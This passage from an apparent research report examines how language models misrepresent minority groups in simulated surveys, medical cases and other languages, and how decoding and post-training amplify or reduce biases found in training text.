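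Da Silva and colleagues reproduced these results and found that the distance between a group's real answers and the model's average answer explained up to 95% of the variation in error. The model gives nearly everyone a similar answer, so it misrepresents the groups whose views are far from that answer. A minority with unusual views is at particular risk when the answer is close to the majority's position. On another topic, the answer may be closer to the minority's position, and the model then predicts the majority less accurately.

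Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, found signs of both random and systematic error in more recent models. They simulated 340 participants in a 2022 American survey, using six demographic facts about each. The table shows results for a question about whether vaccines are safe, with five possible answers from strong agreement to strong disagreement.

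| | Said vaccines are unsafe | Average error for Democrats | Average error for Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 4% | | |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0.61 steps | 0.86 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34% | 0.60 steps | 1.62 steps |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not reported here | 0.58 steps | 1.23 steps |

GPT-5.4-mini overestimated the public's trust and Claude greatly underestimated it, as we would expect from the machine-bias account. Gemini's average was nearly right. But all three models were less accurate about Republicans, which random error would not explain. A simple liberal lean doesn't explain it either, at least for Claude. Its errors suggest that it exaggerated Republicans' doubts about vaccines rather than replacing them with Democrats' confidence.

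The evidence supports a mixture of the three explanations. The overall direction of error depends heavily on the model and the question, so a correction that works for one model may make another less accurate. But several models predict some groups' opinions less accurately than others', and models usually predict too narrow a range of views within a group.

### Predicting experiments by subgroup

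Researchers also use simulated respondents to predict the results of experiments, such as whether a message changes people's attitudes. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate American participants in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and the predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in 2026.

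A high correlation between predicted and actual effects doesn't guarantee that the predicted effects are the right size. If a model predicted every effect at five times its true size, the correlation would still be perfect. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which models overestimated effects by a factor of 2 to 10 and got the direction of significant effects wrong 10% to 32% of the time.

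Predictions that are good overall may not be equally good for every group. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compares estimates for different groups across GPT, Gemini and Claude models, with two kinds of prompt for each. If thin training text were the main problem, the gap between participants from countries with high and low internet access would be expected to be consistent. For Gemini, the gap was significantly positive with both prompts. For Claude it was significantly negative with one of them, and for GPT it was not significant with either. The gap between left-wing and right-wing participants also changed sign from model to model. These results fit machine bias better than a steady disadvantage for groups with less text.

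### Training on survey answers

If web text contains too little information about how groups differ, developers can add data that supplies it. Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, which improved predictions for studies the models were not trained on.

Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained a model on published statistics instead of individual answers. The data were more than 12 million group results from about 40 European countries, such as one age band's answers to one question. The model takes the national result and predicts how a group differs from it. On opinion surveys of the kinds used in training, it got the direction of group differences right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a conventional statistical model and 81% to 83% for two versions of Claude Opus 5.

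Imam also measured error as the percentage of a group's predicted answers that would have to change to match the survey. On 278 questions kept out of training, this error was 5.6% when every group was given the national figure, 5.1% for the statistical model and 4.5% for Imam's model. Imam's error is 12% lower than the statistical model's in relative terms but about half a percentage point lower in absolute terms, partly because most of these groups differ little from their country as a whole.

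The gains also have limits. Nearly all of those 278 questions came from survey series in the training data, and on a separate set of new questions both Claude models were more accurate than Imam's model. For surveys conducted after the underlying base model was released, repeating each group's last published gap from the national figure also worked better than Imam's model. Imam founded the company that sells the system and has not released its data or weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the study. The method can learn only about groups for which someone publishes separate results, usually those defined by age, sex, education or region. A small religious or ethnic minority may be missing from survey tables as well as from the web.

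Cultural fine-tuning is meant to adapt a model to a whole country. Da Silva and colleagues trained six open models on 50 World Values Survey questions and 1,000 paraphrases, using answers based on Mexican respondents, then tested them on the four other questions. The match with Mexico's average answers improved by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the combined score for representing groups within Mexico fell by 0.010. The models became worse at reproducing how much Mexicans differ from one another, and the median score for amount of variation fell from 0.62 to 0.42. The structure score hardly changed.

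The training data probably explains this result. Each question came with a target answer derived from national results, so the models could learn what Mexicans say on average but not how a young student in Mexico differs from an older homemaker. For Germany, the same procedure did not reliably improve even predictions of the national average. In a smaller test on one model, training on whole distributions of answers preserved more of the variation and structure in the responses.

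### Correcting a model with a small human sample

Researchers can also leave the model as it is and measure its error directly. They interview a small random sample of the group, have the model predict the same people's answers, and use the difference to correct its predictions for a much larger set of profiles:

corrected share = human share + λ × (model's share for all profiles − model's share for the people interviewed)

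λ controls how much the model contributes. Suppose researchers interview 100 members of a minority, and 40% support a proposal. The model predicts 57% support among those 100 people and 55% across 2,000 profiles from the same group. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 40 + (55 − 57) = 38%. The model alone would have been wrong by about 15 points.

Removing the model's bias in this way can leave the estimate less precise than the interviews alone. In the example, the 100 interviews have a standard error of 4.9 points. If the model's answers correlate with individuals' answers at 0.28, as Suchecki and Florès found for Gemini, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 6 points, because the model adds noise. Lowering λ to its best value, about 0.28, reduces the standard error to 4.7 points. The model then improves precision as much as about eight extra interviews would. With a correlation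 of 0.7, it would improve precision as much as nearly a hundred. A model's accuracy about individuals therefore matters even to someone who only wants a group average.

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) reports that, in experiments on individuals, the typical error in the estimated effects was 0.224 for the uncorrected model and 0.112 when researchers had human answers for 25% of the sample. Part of that improvement may come from the human answers alone, so the relevant comparison is with a human sample of the same size and no model. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when several methods of combining human answers with model predictions improve precision, and provide software to help researchers divide a budget between interviews and simulations.

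A model's value also depends on what it is used to predict. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) estimates how many human observations a model's existing knowledge can replace. For American households, the estimate ranged from about 20 observations for hourly wages to about 600 for home ownership.

Correcting a model's predictions is hardest for small groups, because an ordinary survey reaches few of their members. A representative sample of 1,000 people contains about 20 from a group that makes up 2% of the population. Their average answer to a yes-or-no question has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, and a model that predicts individuals poorly can reduce that error only slightly. Researchers who want a reliable figure for such a group have to interview more of its members.

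## Patients and languages that training text covers thinly

Wrong predictions about a group can affect its members' medical treatment as well as surveys of their opinions. For example, a model advising a doctor might underestimate how common a disease is among people like the patient. Medicine is also a good subject for testing whether biases in predictions come from the training text, because for some diseases researchers can compare how often the text mentions a group, what a model predicts, and how many members of the group have the disease.

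### Mentions of a disease and cases of it

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for American ethnic groups. They searched the Pile, a public collection of English training text, for passages that mention one of 89 diseases near a word for one of these groups. For 15 of the diseases, they also had rates from a national health survey. They then measured the probability a model assigned to sentences stating that patients with a disease usually belong to a particular group.

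The number of mentions depends on a group's size as well as its disease rate, so mentions and rates are not directly comparable. For diabetes, the table adjusts for this by multiplying each group's rate by its share of the population to estimate its share of all cases in the five groups. The census figures come from *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024).

| Group | Rate of diabetes | Share of cases | Share of mentions in the Pile | Llama 3's ranking |
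|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.6% | 50% | 48% | 2nd |
| Black | 13.1% | 16% | 27% | 3rd |
| Hispanic | 13.2% | 25% | 9% | 5th |
| Asian | 11.4% | 7% | 11% | 1st |
| Indigenous | 23.5% | 2% | 5% | 4th |

Per case of diabetes, the text mentions Black people nearly five times as often as Hispanic people. The estimate is rough, because "black" and "white" are also colours and the survey adjusts its rates for age, but Hispanic patients still have the fewest mentions per case of any group.

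Llama 3's ranking matches neither the text nor the survey. It put Asian people first and Hispanic people last for all 15 diseases, while the survey put Indigenous people first for ten of them. Since the top and bottom groups were the same for asthma, deafness and liver failure, the model was probably responding to the wording of the sentence rather than to anything it had learned about the disease. Chen and colleagues did not ask the models for the rates directly, so the test may have missed some of what they had learned.

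The comparison is more informative for Pythia and Mamba, two model families trained only on the Pile. Their rankings usually followed the number of mentions more closely than the real rates, with which they had almost no correlation. But mention counts explain only part of the models' predictions, because the top-ranked ethnic group often differed between the models and the text, and the larger models followed the text's balance of men and women less closely than the smaller ones did.

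### The patients that models invent

Teachers and software developers sometimes ask a model to write descriptions of example patients. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, had GPT-4 write 1,000 of these for each of 18 conditions. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in women and in people of African ancestry. Of GPT-4's sarcoidosis patients, 97% were Black and 81% were Black women. Asking the model to consider how common each disease is in different groups made little difference. Asking it to avoid bias made it write too many female and Black patients for every disease.

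Hansen and colleagues looked for the source of these errors in RedPajama, a public collection that imitates the training text of the first Llama model. Words for Black people made up 46% of the racial terms near disease names, although Black Americans are 12% of the population. GPT-4 overrepresented Black patients even more, especially for hypertension, prostate cancer and lupus. It also overrepresented Hispanic people with tuberculosis, although the text mentioned them too rarely. The researchers suggest that a model might connect a group with a disease indirectly, for example through poverty. GPT-4's training text may also differ from RedPajama.

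Sex is easier to compare because the words for it aren't mistaken for colours. In the Pile, men account for 50% of the mentions of hypertension that occur with a word for men or women. According to *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, men are about 49% of real patients with hypertension but 88% of those GPT-4 invented. GPT-4o invented too many men for 11 of the 15 conditions tested, compared with 14 for GPT-4, and by a smaller average margin.

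Models developed in China make a similar error. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three of them against Chinese national data. The model with the largest male skew made 79% of its hypertension patients male, when the true figure was 42%. All three also generated too many patients who were Han Chinese, were well educated or had high incomes.

Some of this exaggeration probably comes from the task. If 60% of patients with a disease are women, a model that always describes the most typical patient will describe a woman every time, even if it has learned the right percentage.

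In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the GPT-4 experiment with 36,000 fictional patients written by o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. These newer models, which reason before answering, did no better than GPT-4 had in Zack and colleagues' published figures.

| Model | Typical overrepresentation of Black patients | Conditions with an error above 20 points for at least one racial group |
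|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15 points | 12 of 18 |
| o3-mini | 44 points | 14 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 points | 16 of 18 |

In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, the model described a disease as "more prevalent in" some group and chose a patient from that group without using any figures. Both models also consistently overrepresented the majority sex. These findings are consistent with the models selecting a typical patient, and reasoning may have made that selection more deliberate.

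In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 on ten diseases. They told the models to follow each disease's real racial distribution, but all five departed from it significantly for every disease. GPT-4.1 came closest overall. The leading models of late 2026 are newer and might follow the instruction better.

### How a wrong base rate changes a diagnosis

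Whether an unrealistic set of invented patients leads to a wrong diagnosis depends on how much other information the model has about the patient being diagnosed. In medicine, a disease's base rate is its probability before considering any symptoms or tests.

Suppose an Indigenous American patient comes from a group in which 23.5% of people have diabetes. A model that has learned mostly about White patients instead uses the White rate of 8.6%. The patient is tired and thirsty, symptoms we assume are three times as common in people with diabetes as in people without it. A blood test is then positive, which we assume is 200 times as common in people with diabetes as in people without it.

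| Evidence so far | Probability with the correct base rate | Probability with the wrong base rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 8.6% |
| Symptoms | 48% | 22% |
| Symptoms and positive test | 99.5% | 98.3% |

The wrong base rate makes the odds too low by a factor of 3.3 in every row. This error changes the probability most near the middle of the scale, so adding the symptoms widens the gap between the wrong and correct probabilities from 15 percentage points to 26. Adding the test result then nearly closes the gap.

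However, the test helps the patient only if someone orders it. If the model recommends a test only when the probability exceeds 30%, it will recommend the test if it uses the correct base rate but not if it uses the wrong one. The wrong base rate can therefore prevent the test that would have corrected the error.

A group's rate is also a crude estimate of one person's risk. Body weight, family history and previous test results are usually better evidence, and a doctor who has them needs to rely less on ethnicity. Hansen and colleagues warn that models may treat the effects of social conditions as an inborn tendency to become ill.

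In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how models respond to clear and ambiguous evidence. They wrote 1,152 patient descriptions and gave them to ten model versions from five families. Half of the descriptions plainly met the criteria for anorexia, and the other half used vaguer language that could also suggest depression. The descriptions in each matched pair differed in only one demographic detail.

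The models diagnosed anorexia in nearly all the clear cases, regardless of the patient's identity. In the ambiguous cases, they did so only 24% of the time, and the patient's identity had a large effect on the diagnosis. The odds of a depression diagnosis were six times as high for Black patients as for White patients with the same symptoms, and more than nine times as high for Latino patients. If a White patient had a 30% chance of being diagnosed with depression, a Black patient with the same symptoms would have a 72% chance.

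Base rates of depression don't seem to justify differences of that size, since average depression scores in American surveys differ only slightly between these groups. Clinicians often overlook anorexia in men, but the models were less likely to diagnose it in women, so they didn't simply copy the best-known human bias.

GPT-4's diagnoses in Zack and colleagues' study are also hard to explain as a sensible use of base rates. The researchers changed only the patient's race or sex in 19 teaching cases, chosen because the expected diagnoses should be the same for everyone. In seven cases, the change significantly affected how high GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis. In the case of a teenager with a sore throat, it ranked infectious mononucleosis first for every White patient but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. For the rest of these men, it ranked gonorrhoea of the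 throat first. GPT-4 did not consistently rank the correct diagnosis higher for groups in which the disease is more common, and no one group did worst in every case.

On ten emergency cases from the same collection, Xing and Gouliev found no significant racial differences in the rankings of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, but several in Grok 3's. When they connected DeepSeek V3 to a web search and a database of cases with experts' diagnoses, the average difference between groups shrank from about 0.26 places in the ranking to about 0.16, though some other measures did not improve. This result shows more about access to expert answers than about searching the web, because the system gave the database 90% of the weight and the database contained the same kind of expert lists that the researchers used for scoring.

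### Pain treatment as a counterexample

Doctors in the United States give Black and Hispanic patients less treatment for pain than White patients, so one might expect a model trained on medical text to do the same. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, and others gave only a name that suggested them.

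None of the 1,386 comparisons across the models showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The researchers could rule out average differences of one point or more on a pain scale from 0 to 10, and in nearly all comparisons on the clinicians' cases they could rule out a quarter of a point. Their evidence on opioid prescriptions is less precise, and in the first part of the study, which covered four models, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The few significant differences within single models favoured Black patients.

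The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. For the same White male patients, one configuration chose the higher opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%. A hospital that checked only for racial differences would miss this much larger disparity between its patients and another hospital's.

Young and Matthews cite a test that found racial differences in how GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated pain, and conclude that a model can learn the disparity from text but need not keep it. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) provides more evidence that the training text matters. Models trained on a large collection of healthcare text prescribed opioids too readily to some ethnic groups and too rarely to older people, while models trained on general web text had different patterns. Post-training may have removed such differences from the newer models, but the pain study did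 not test this. Its cases also described broken bones, kidney stones and recent surgery, where a model's prior assumptions have less influence than in ambiguous cases.

### Simulated patients in mental health

Researchers and companies can use a model to simulate a population of patients, for instance to test a screening service. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) checked four low-cost models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and GLM-4.7) against a national health survey. Each model answered a depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 24, as members of 120 groups defined by race, gender identity, income and relationship status. Keough prompted the models to base their answers on how likely the symptoms were for each group.

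Individual answers looked realistic. A diagnosis of depression requires either low mood or a loss of interest, and 97% of the simulated patients with raised scores met this rule. But the scores were too high in every group that Keough could check, by 2.8 to 5.5 points. About 18% of simulated patients reached the usual threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of American adults. Yet none of the 14,400 simulated patients in the main comparison had a severe score of 20 or more, while about one adult in 170 does in the survey.

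Differences between groups came out wrong in several ways.

| Difference in average score | Survey | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | +0.33 | −0.13 |
| Hispanic minus White | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| Asian minus White | −0.76 | −1.07 |
| Low income minus high income | +2.02 | +4.75 |

In the simulation, the differences in depression between White Americans and Black or Hispanic Americans disappeared, and the difference between income groups more than doubled. A researcher who used it to study inequality would greatly overestimate how much income matters and miss the racial and ethnic differences. The averages also hid disagreement between the models. Two simulated Black patients as slightly more depressed than White patients, as in the survey, and the other two simulated them as less depressed.

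These errors vary with group and income, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct them. The models also linked symptoms to each other differently for different groups, so correcting each group separately would still leave some of the problem. Simulated answers were least stable for transgender patients, and the national survey has no figures to check them against.

Some of the excess may come from the comparison. Keough's survey data end in 2018, and depression scores have since risen. Using data from 2021 to 2023 reduces the errors by about one point but doesn't remove any of them. The prompts also resembled a clinic visit, and clinic patients tend to have more symptoms than the general public, which could account for roughly half of the overall excess. Neither problem would easily explain why the racial differences vanished.

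It is less clear whether thin training text caused these errors. Keough did not measure the training text, and the models overestimated White patients' scores by slightly more than those of the other racial groups. If models simply did worst on the groups their training text covers least, we would expect the opposite.

### Rare diseases

The evidence that exposure affects accuracy is clearer for rare diseases. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) compares eight small language models with a program that retrieves diseases that match a patient's phenotype (observable signs and symptoms). The table shows their scores both when patients are weighted equally and when diseases are.

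| System | Averaged over | Less rare diseases | Rarest diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language models | Patients | 7–41% | 0.7–4.6% |
| Small language models | Diseases | About 10% | 1.3–4.9% |
| Phenotype retrieval | Patients | 31.4% | 25.6% |
| Phenotype retrieval | Diseases | 12.7% | 23.3% |

The language models' scores fell by a factor of 9 to 25 on the rarest diseases when averaged over patients, but by a factor of only 2 to 6 when averaged over diseases. This is because a few diseases famous from textbooks account for many of the patients in the less rare group. The models recognised those diseases well but did poorly on many others that are equally common in the world.

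This suggests that how often text mentions a disease may matter more than how many people have it. *One Score, Two Decisions* also discusses another team's analysis, which found that accuracy did not decline as diseases became rarer. That team attributed the differences in accuracy to how often diseases were mentioned in PubMed, a database of medical research. Neither analysis fully separates the two causes, since rare diseases usually get fewer mentions.

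The retrieval program's scores fell much less, and rose when every disease counted equally. Results from small models overstate the advantage of retrieval, because larger models have stored far more rare facts. But even a model that can name the disease benefits from checking its description, especially if the model has confused that disease with a more familiar one.

A model could fail on many neglected diseases and still lose little on standard tests. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that malaria accounted for 0.21% of the questions in health benchmarks and tuberculosis for 0.13%, although the two diseases kill more than 1.8 million people a year. A model that got all of those questions wrong would lose about a third of a percentage point from its overall score. Only 4.6% of the questions mentioned a patient over 65, and 6.4% mentioned a child.

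### Three reasons for a wrong answer in another language

Someone who uses a language with little online text may get worse answers for three reasons. The model may not have learned the relevant fact in any language. It may have learned the fact in one language but fail to produce it in the user's. Or it may be able to produce the fact in that language but misinterpret the question or word the answer badly.

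To tell these apart, researchers can choose facts that appear in only one language, such as those in a Wikipedia article with no counterpart in other languages. They ask a model about each fact in that language and in a second one. They then repeat the question in the second language, this time with a passage in the prompt that contains the answer.

| Original language | Second language | Second language with a passage | Likely problem |
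|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Missing knowledge |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Knowledge that doesn't transfer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Poor command of the second language |

A useful way to measure transfer is to take the questions a model answers correctly in the original language and calculate the share it also answers correctly in the second. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right in the original language and 36 of those 60 right in the second, its transfer rate is 60%. The overall score of 36% would combine failures of transfer with the 40 questions the model got wrong in both languages.

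Chen and colleagues' disease rankings show how much a model's output can depend on language. They translated their test sentences into Chinese, French and Spanish and had native speakers check the translations. Qwen1.5-72B ranked Asian people first for 86 of 89 diseases in English and all 89 in Chinese. In Spanish and French, it never ranked them first and usually ranked Black people first instead. The real rates in America don't change with the language of the question, so the model was not drawing on one consistent set of information about disease.

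The researchers also compared versions of Mistral 7B after further training on English text. The table shows for how many diseases each version ranked White people first.

| Version of Mistral 7B | English sentences | Spanish sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38 | 38 |
| Trained on English conversations | 87 | 42 |
| Trained on English biomedical text | 15 | 0 |

The English conversations greatly changed the model's rankings in English but hardly affected those in Spanish. The biomedical text moved both in the same direction, so training in one language sometimes carries over to another. None of these versions came close to the real rates in either language. The test measures the probability of whole sentences, which also depends on grammar and translation, so it can't show exactly which facts transferred.

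A model that never learned a fact needs new training text or a search tool, and translating the question won't help. If the model learned the fact in one language but fails to recall it in the user's, it can translate the question into the first language, reason there and translate the answer back. In the example above, this would raise the score from 36% to about 54% if each translation preserved the meaning 95% of the time and errors were independent. Translation works less well if the model handles the user's language poorly, because it may mistranslate the question. Such a model needs more text in that language, even if the text adds no new facts.

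The choice of exam affects which of these problems researchers notice. A medical exam translated from English tests whether a model can use its medical knowledge in another language. It doesn't cover which drugs a local clinic stocks or which infections are common nearby, so a good score may be a poor guide to how well the model would serve patients there. An exam written by local doctors covers these local details, but a low score on it could reflect any of the three problems.

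Chen and colleagues suspect that the mix of languages in a model's original training text shapes its predictions more than later training does. If so, developers who add medical text only in English may improve the model's answers for English speakers but leave much the same errors in its answers for other patients.

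## Whether a model can be more or less biased than its training text

A model can be more or less biased than its training text, although the word "only" in this report's title implies otherwise. Choosing the most probable answer can add bias when the truth is a mixture of answers and remove it when a question has a single right answer.

### How a 60% share becomes every answer

Suppose 60% of the passages about people in some job describe men and 40% describe women. If a base model fits this text and the software samples from its probabilities, 60% of its stories about people in that job will be about men. If the software always picks the most probable continuation, every story will be about a man. The model's probabilities still match the text, but its output overrepresents men by 40 percentage points.

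Intermediate cases follow a simple formula. Raise each probability to a power γ, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. For two outcomes with shares *p* and 1 − *p*, the new share of the first is

*p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)

| Share in the text | γ = 2 | γ = 5 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 69% | 88% | 98% |
| 80% | 94% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Many models let users change γ through a setting called temperature, which equals 1/γ. Post-training can build a similar change into the weights. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace it to the people who rate answers, who tend to prefer familiar, predictable text. (This Zhang is not the one who studied cipher errors.) Suppose raters' scores equal an answer's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Post-training maximises this score minus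 a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the base model. The best solution multiplies each base probability by the exponential of score/β. Among equally good answers, this amounts to raising the base probabilities to the power

γ = 1 + α/β

Any liking for typical text therefore makes common answers more common, and a weaker penalty for drifting strengthens the effect.

To measure α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings, each pair matched on its correctness rating. Raters still found the more typical answer more helpful, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. Some of this preference may reflect clearer writing, since equally correct answers can differ in quality. The estimates also use the average log probability per token, so they don't directly give γ for a whole answer. The automatic scorers that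 developers train on such ratings can increase the bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that standard training pipelines magnify subtle quirks in the ratings.

### Jobs and gender in the text, the model and the workforce

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared how women were represented in 220 occupations in a model's training text, in its output and in American labour statistics. The model was OLMo 7B, an earlier relative of the OLMo-2 models. In a sample of the training text, words referring to women outnumbered words referring to men for only 28 of the occupations, and women's share was generally lower than in the labour statistics. The researchers then had three versions of the model write more than three million short texts about people in these jobs.

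Their main score is the average distance from an even split between men and women. A job with a 75–25 split scores 0.25.

| Source | Average distance from an even split | Typical direction |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 0.25 | Too few women |
| Base model | 0.35 | Too few women |
| After training on example answers | 0.21 | Closest to the workforce |
| After further training on preferences | 0.25 | Too many women |

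The base model exaggerated the skew of its training text, scoring higher than the text in 21 of 22 sectors. Some of the increase may come from the method, because the researchers searched the training text sentence by sentence but classified each of the model's responses as a whole, excluding any that mentioned both men and women.

The bottom row shows why the choice of standard matters. The final model was as far from an even split as the training text was, but mostly in the opposite direction. A low score doesn't guarantee accuracy, because many real occupations are far from evenly split.

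Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, through each stage of post-training. They asked it for stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying gender. The odds that the worker was a woman rose at every stage and ended at 3.14 times the base model's. If the base model had written about women half the time, the final model would do so about 76% of the time. Except in the most male-dominated jobs, women were more common in the stories than in the American workforce.

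Post-training shifted the predictions for nearly every occupation in the same direction, but the stereotyped differences between jobs remained. In the predictions, carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women, and secretaries and nurses the most likely.

The example answers used in post-training don't explain the shift. Words for women were only 7.7% more common in them than words for men, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. One possible cause is that models reuse the same heroine across stories. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) notes that each model has favourite names, such as Elara for Google's Gemma. Reusing a heroine could put more women in stories without changing what the model has learned about the workforce, but Gadhia and colleagues did not test this explanation.

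The two studies found opposite biases in base models. In Thaler's study, the text included too few women, while OLMo 3's base model already wrote about too many in nearly all of the 84 occupations. The models had different training text and the researchers used different prompts, so it is risky to generalise from either study. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found that four versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, underrepresented women by an average of 20 to 31 percentage points. In one version, 22% of the social workers were women, compared with 82% of those in the American workforce.

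### Loss of variety in assistant models

Amplification also affects outputs unrelated to gender. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured it in 13 versions of OLMo 3. They gave each version the same prompts from 15 tasks, collected 16 answers per prompt, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

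| Version | Example answers | Preferences | Checked answers | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (trained only on rewards) | – | – | – | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety while imitating reasoning written by just two other models. The Instruct model learned from a wider range of sources and lost more during preference training. The loss seems to depend on the data as well as the method, which may explain why other research, cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, attributes it to preference training and finds that training on example answers preserves variety.

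Losing variety isn't always harmful, because some of the lost answers are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues separated the removal of wrong answers from the loss of correct ones by measuring variety among correct answers alone. Only 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, so most of it came from removing mistakes, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. The Think model's variety fell by 78% on questions about contested values, where a narrower range of answers is much harder to defend.

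Post-training isn't the only reason a model's output can be less varied than its training text. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), small models trained on an artificial language, without human ratings, were mostly less varied than the language itself, although those with the least training data were more varied.

Different models also tend to give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected metaphors about time from 25 models. Most compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Across 100 open-ended requests, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where unrelated answers score 0.1 to 0.2.

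Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request will always look alike by this measure. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, yet 80.5% of the answers from 15 newer models still used the river metaphor. Neither team asked people for metaphors, and "time is a river" is a familiar one, so it is unclear how much of this repetition the models added.

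Prompts can restore some of the variety. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, which increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. When they asked models to name an American state, the models kept answering California or Texas. But when they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over the states, its answer came close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, the public text collection. The prompt undid the amplification, but frequencies in text may still differ from those in the world.

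### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Now suppose a question has one right answer, and 60% of the texts that answer it get it right. A model that fits those texts gives the right answer 60% of the time if we sample from it, and every time if we take its most probable answer. Taking the most probable answer turned a mixed profession into an all-male one, but here it makes the model more accurate than the average author it learned from.

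Choosing the most probable answer can make a model more accurate than its individual sources when most of them are right and their mistakes are independent. If each source has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, a majority of 11 independent sources is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. But if 60% of the texts repeat the same misconception, a model that chooses the most probable answer will be wrong every time.

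Numerical estimates behave similarly. Suppose *n* sources estimate the size of a crowd, each with a typical error σ, and the correlation between any two sources' errors is ρ. The typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

With σ = 10, measured in thousands of people:

| Sources | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

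As *n* grows, the second term under the square root approaches zero, leaving only the first. If many reports rely on the organiser's own count, collecting more reports won't correct an error in that count. Newspapers' neglect of heart disease is the same kind of shared error.

Combining models has the same limit. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may add little variety if their training overlaps.

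A model can also be more accurate than its average source by giving more weight to reliable sources. Suppose forums supply 90% of the text on a subject and are right half the time, while reference works supply 10% and are right 99% of the time. A random passage is right about 55% of the time. If a prompt reads like the start of an encyclopedia entry and shifts 90% of the weight to reference works, the figure rises to about 94%. Training on text alone can teach the model what each kind of source reads like, but someone has to choose a prompt or post-training that favours the reliable kind.

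### Rules, checked answers and discoveries

A model that has learned general rules can go beyond its sources. It needs a source for a person's birthday, but if it has learned to compare decimals, it can identify the larger of two numbers that no document has compared. It can also be right where a document contains a mistake.

Developers can reinforce such abilities in subjects like mathematics and coding by rewarding answers that a program verifies as correct, however rare those answers are in text. On a set of school mathematics problems, OLMo 3's base model was right 56% of the time on a single attempt, and the final Think model 93%. All the versions that Karouzos and colleagues tested found a correct answer to 94% to 97% of the problems within 16 attempts, so post-training mainly made an existing ability more reliable. Most of Think's gain probably came from imitating the reasoning in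 example answers from stronger models, rather than from checked rewards. The RL-Zero versions, which skipped the example answers, were right only 49% to 61% of the time, although some had trained on subjects other than mathematics.

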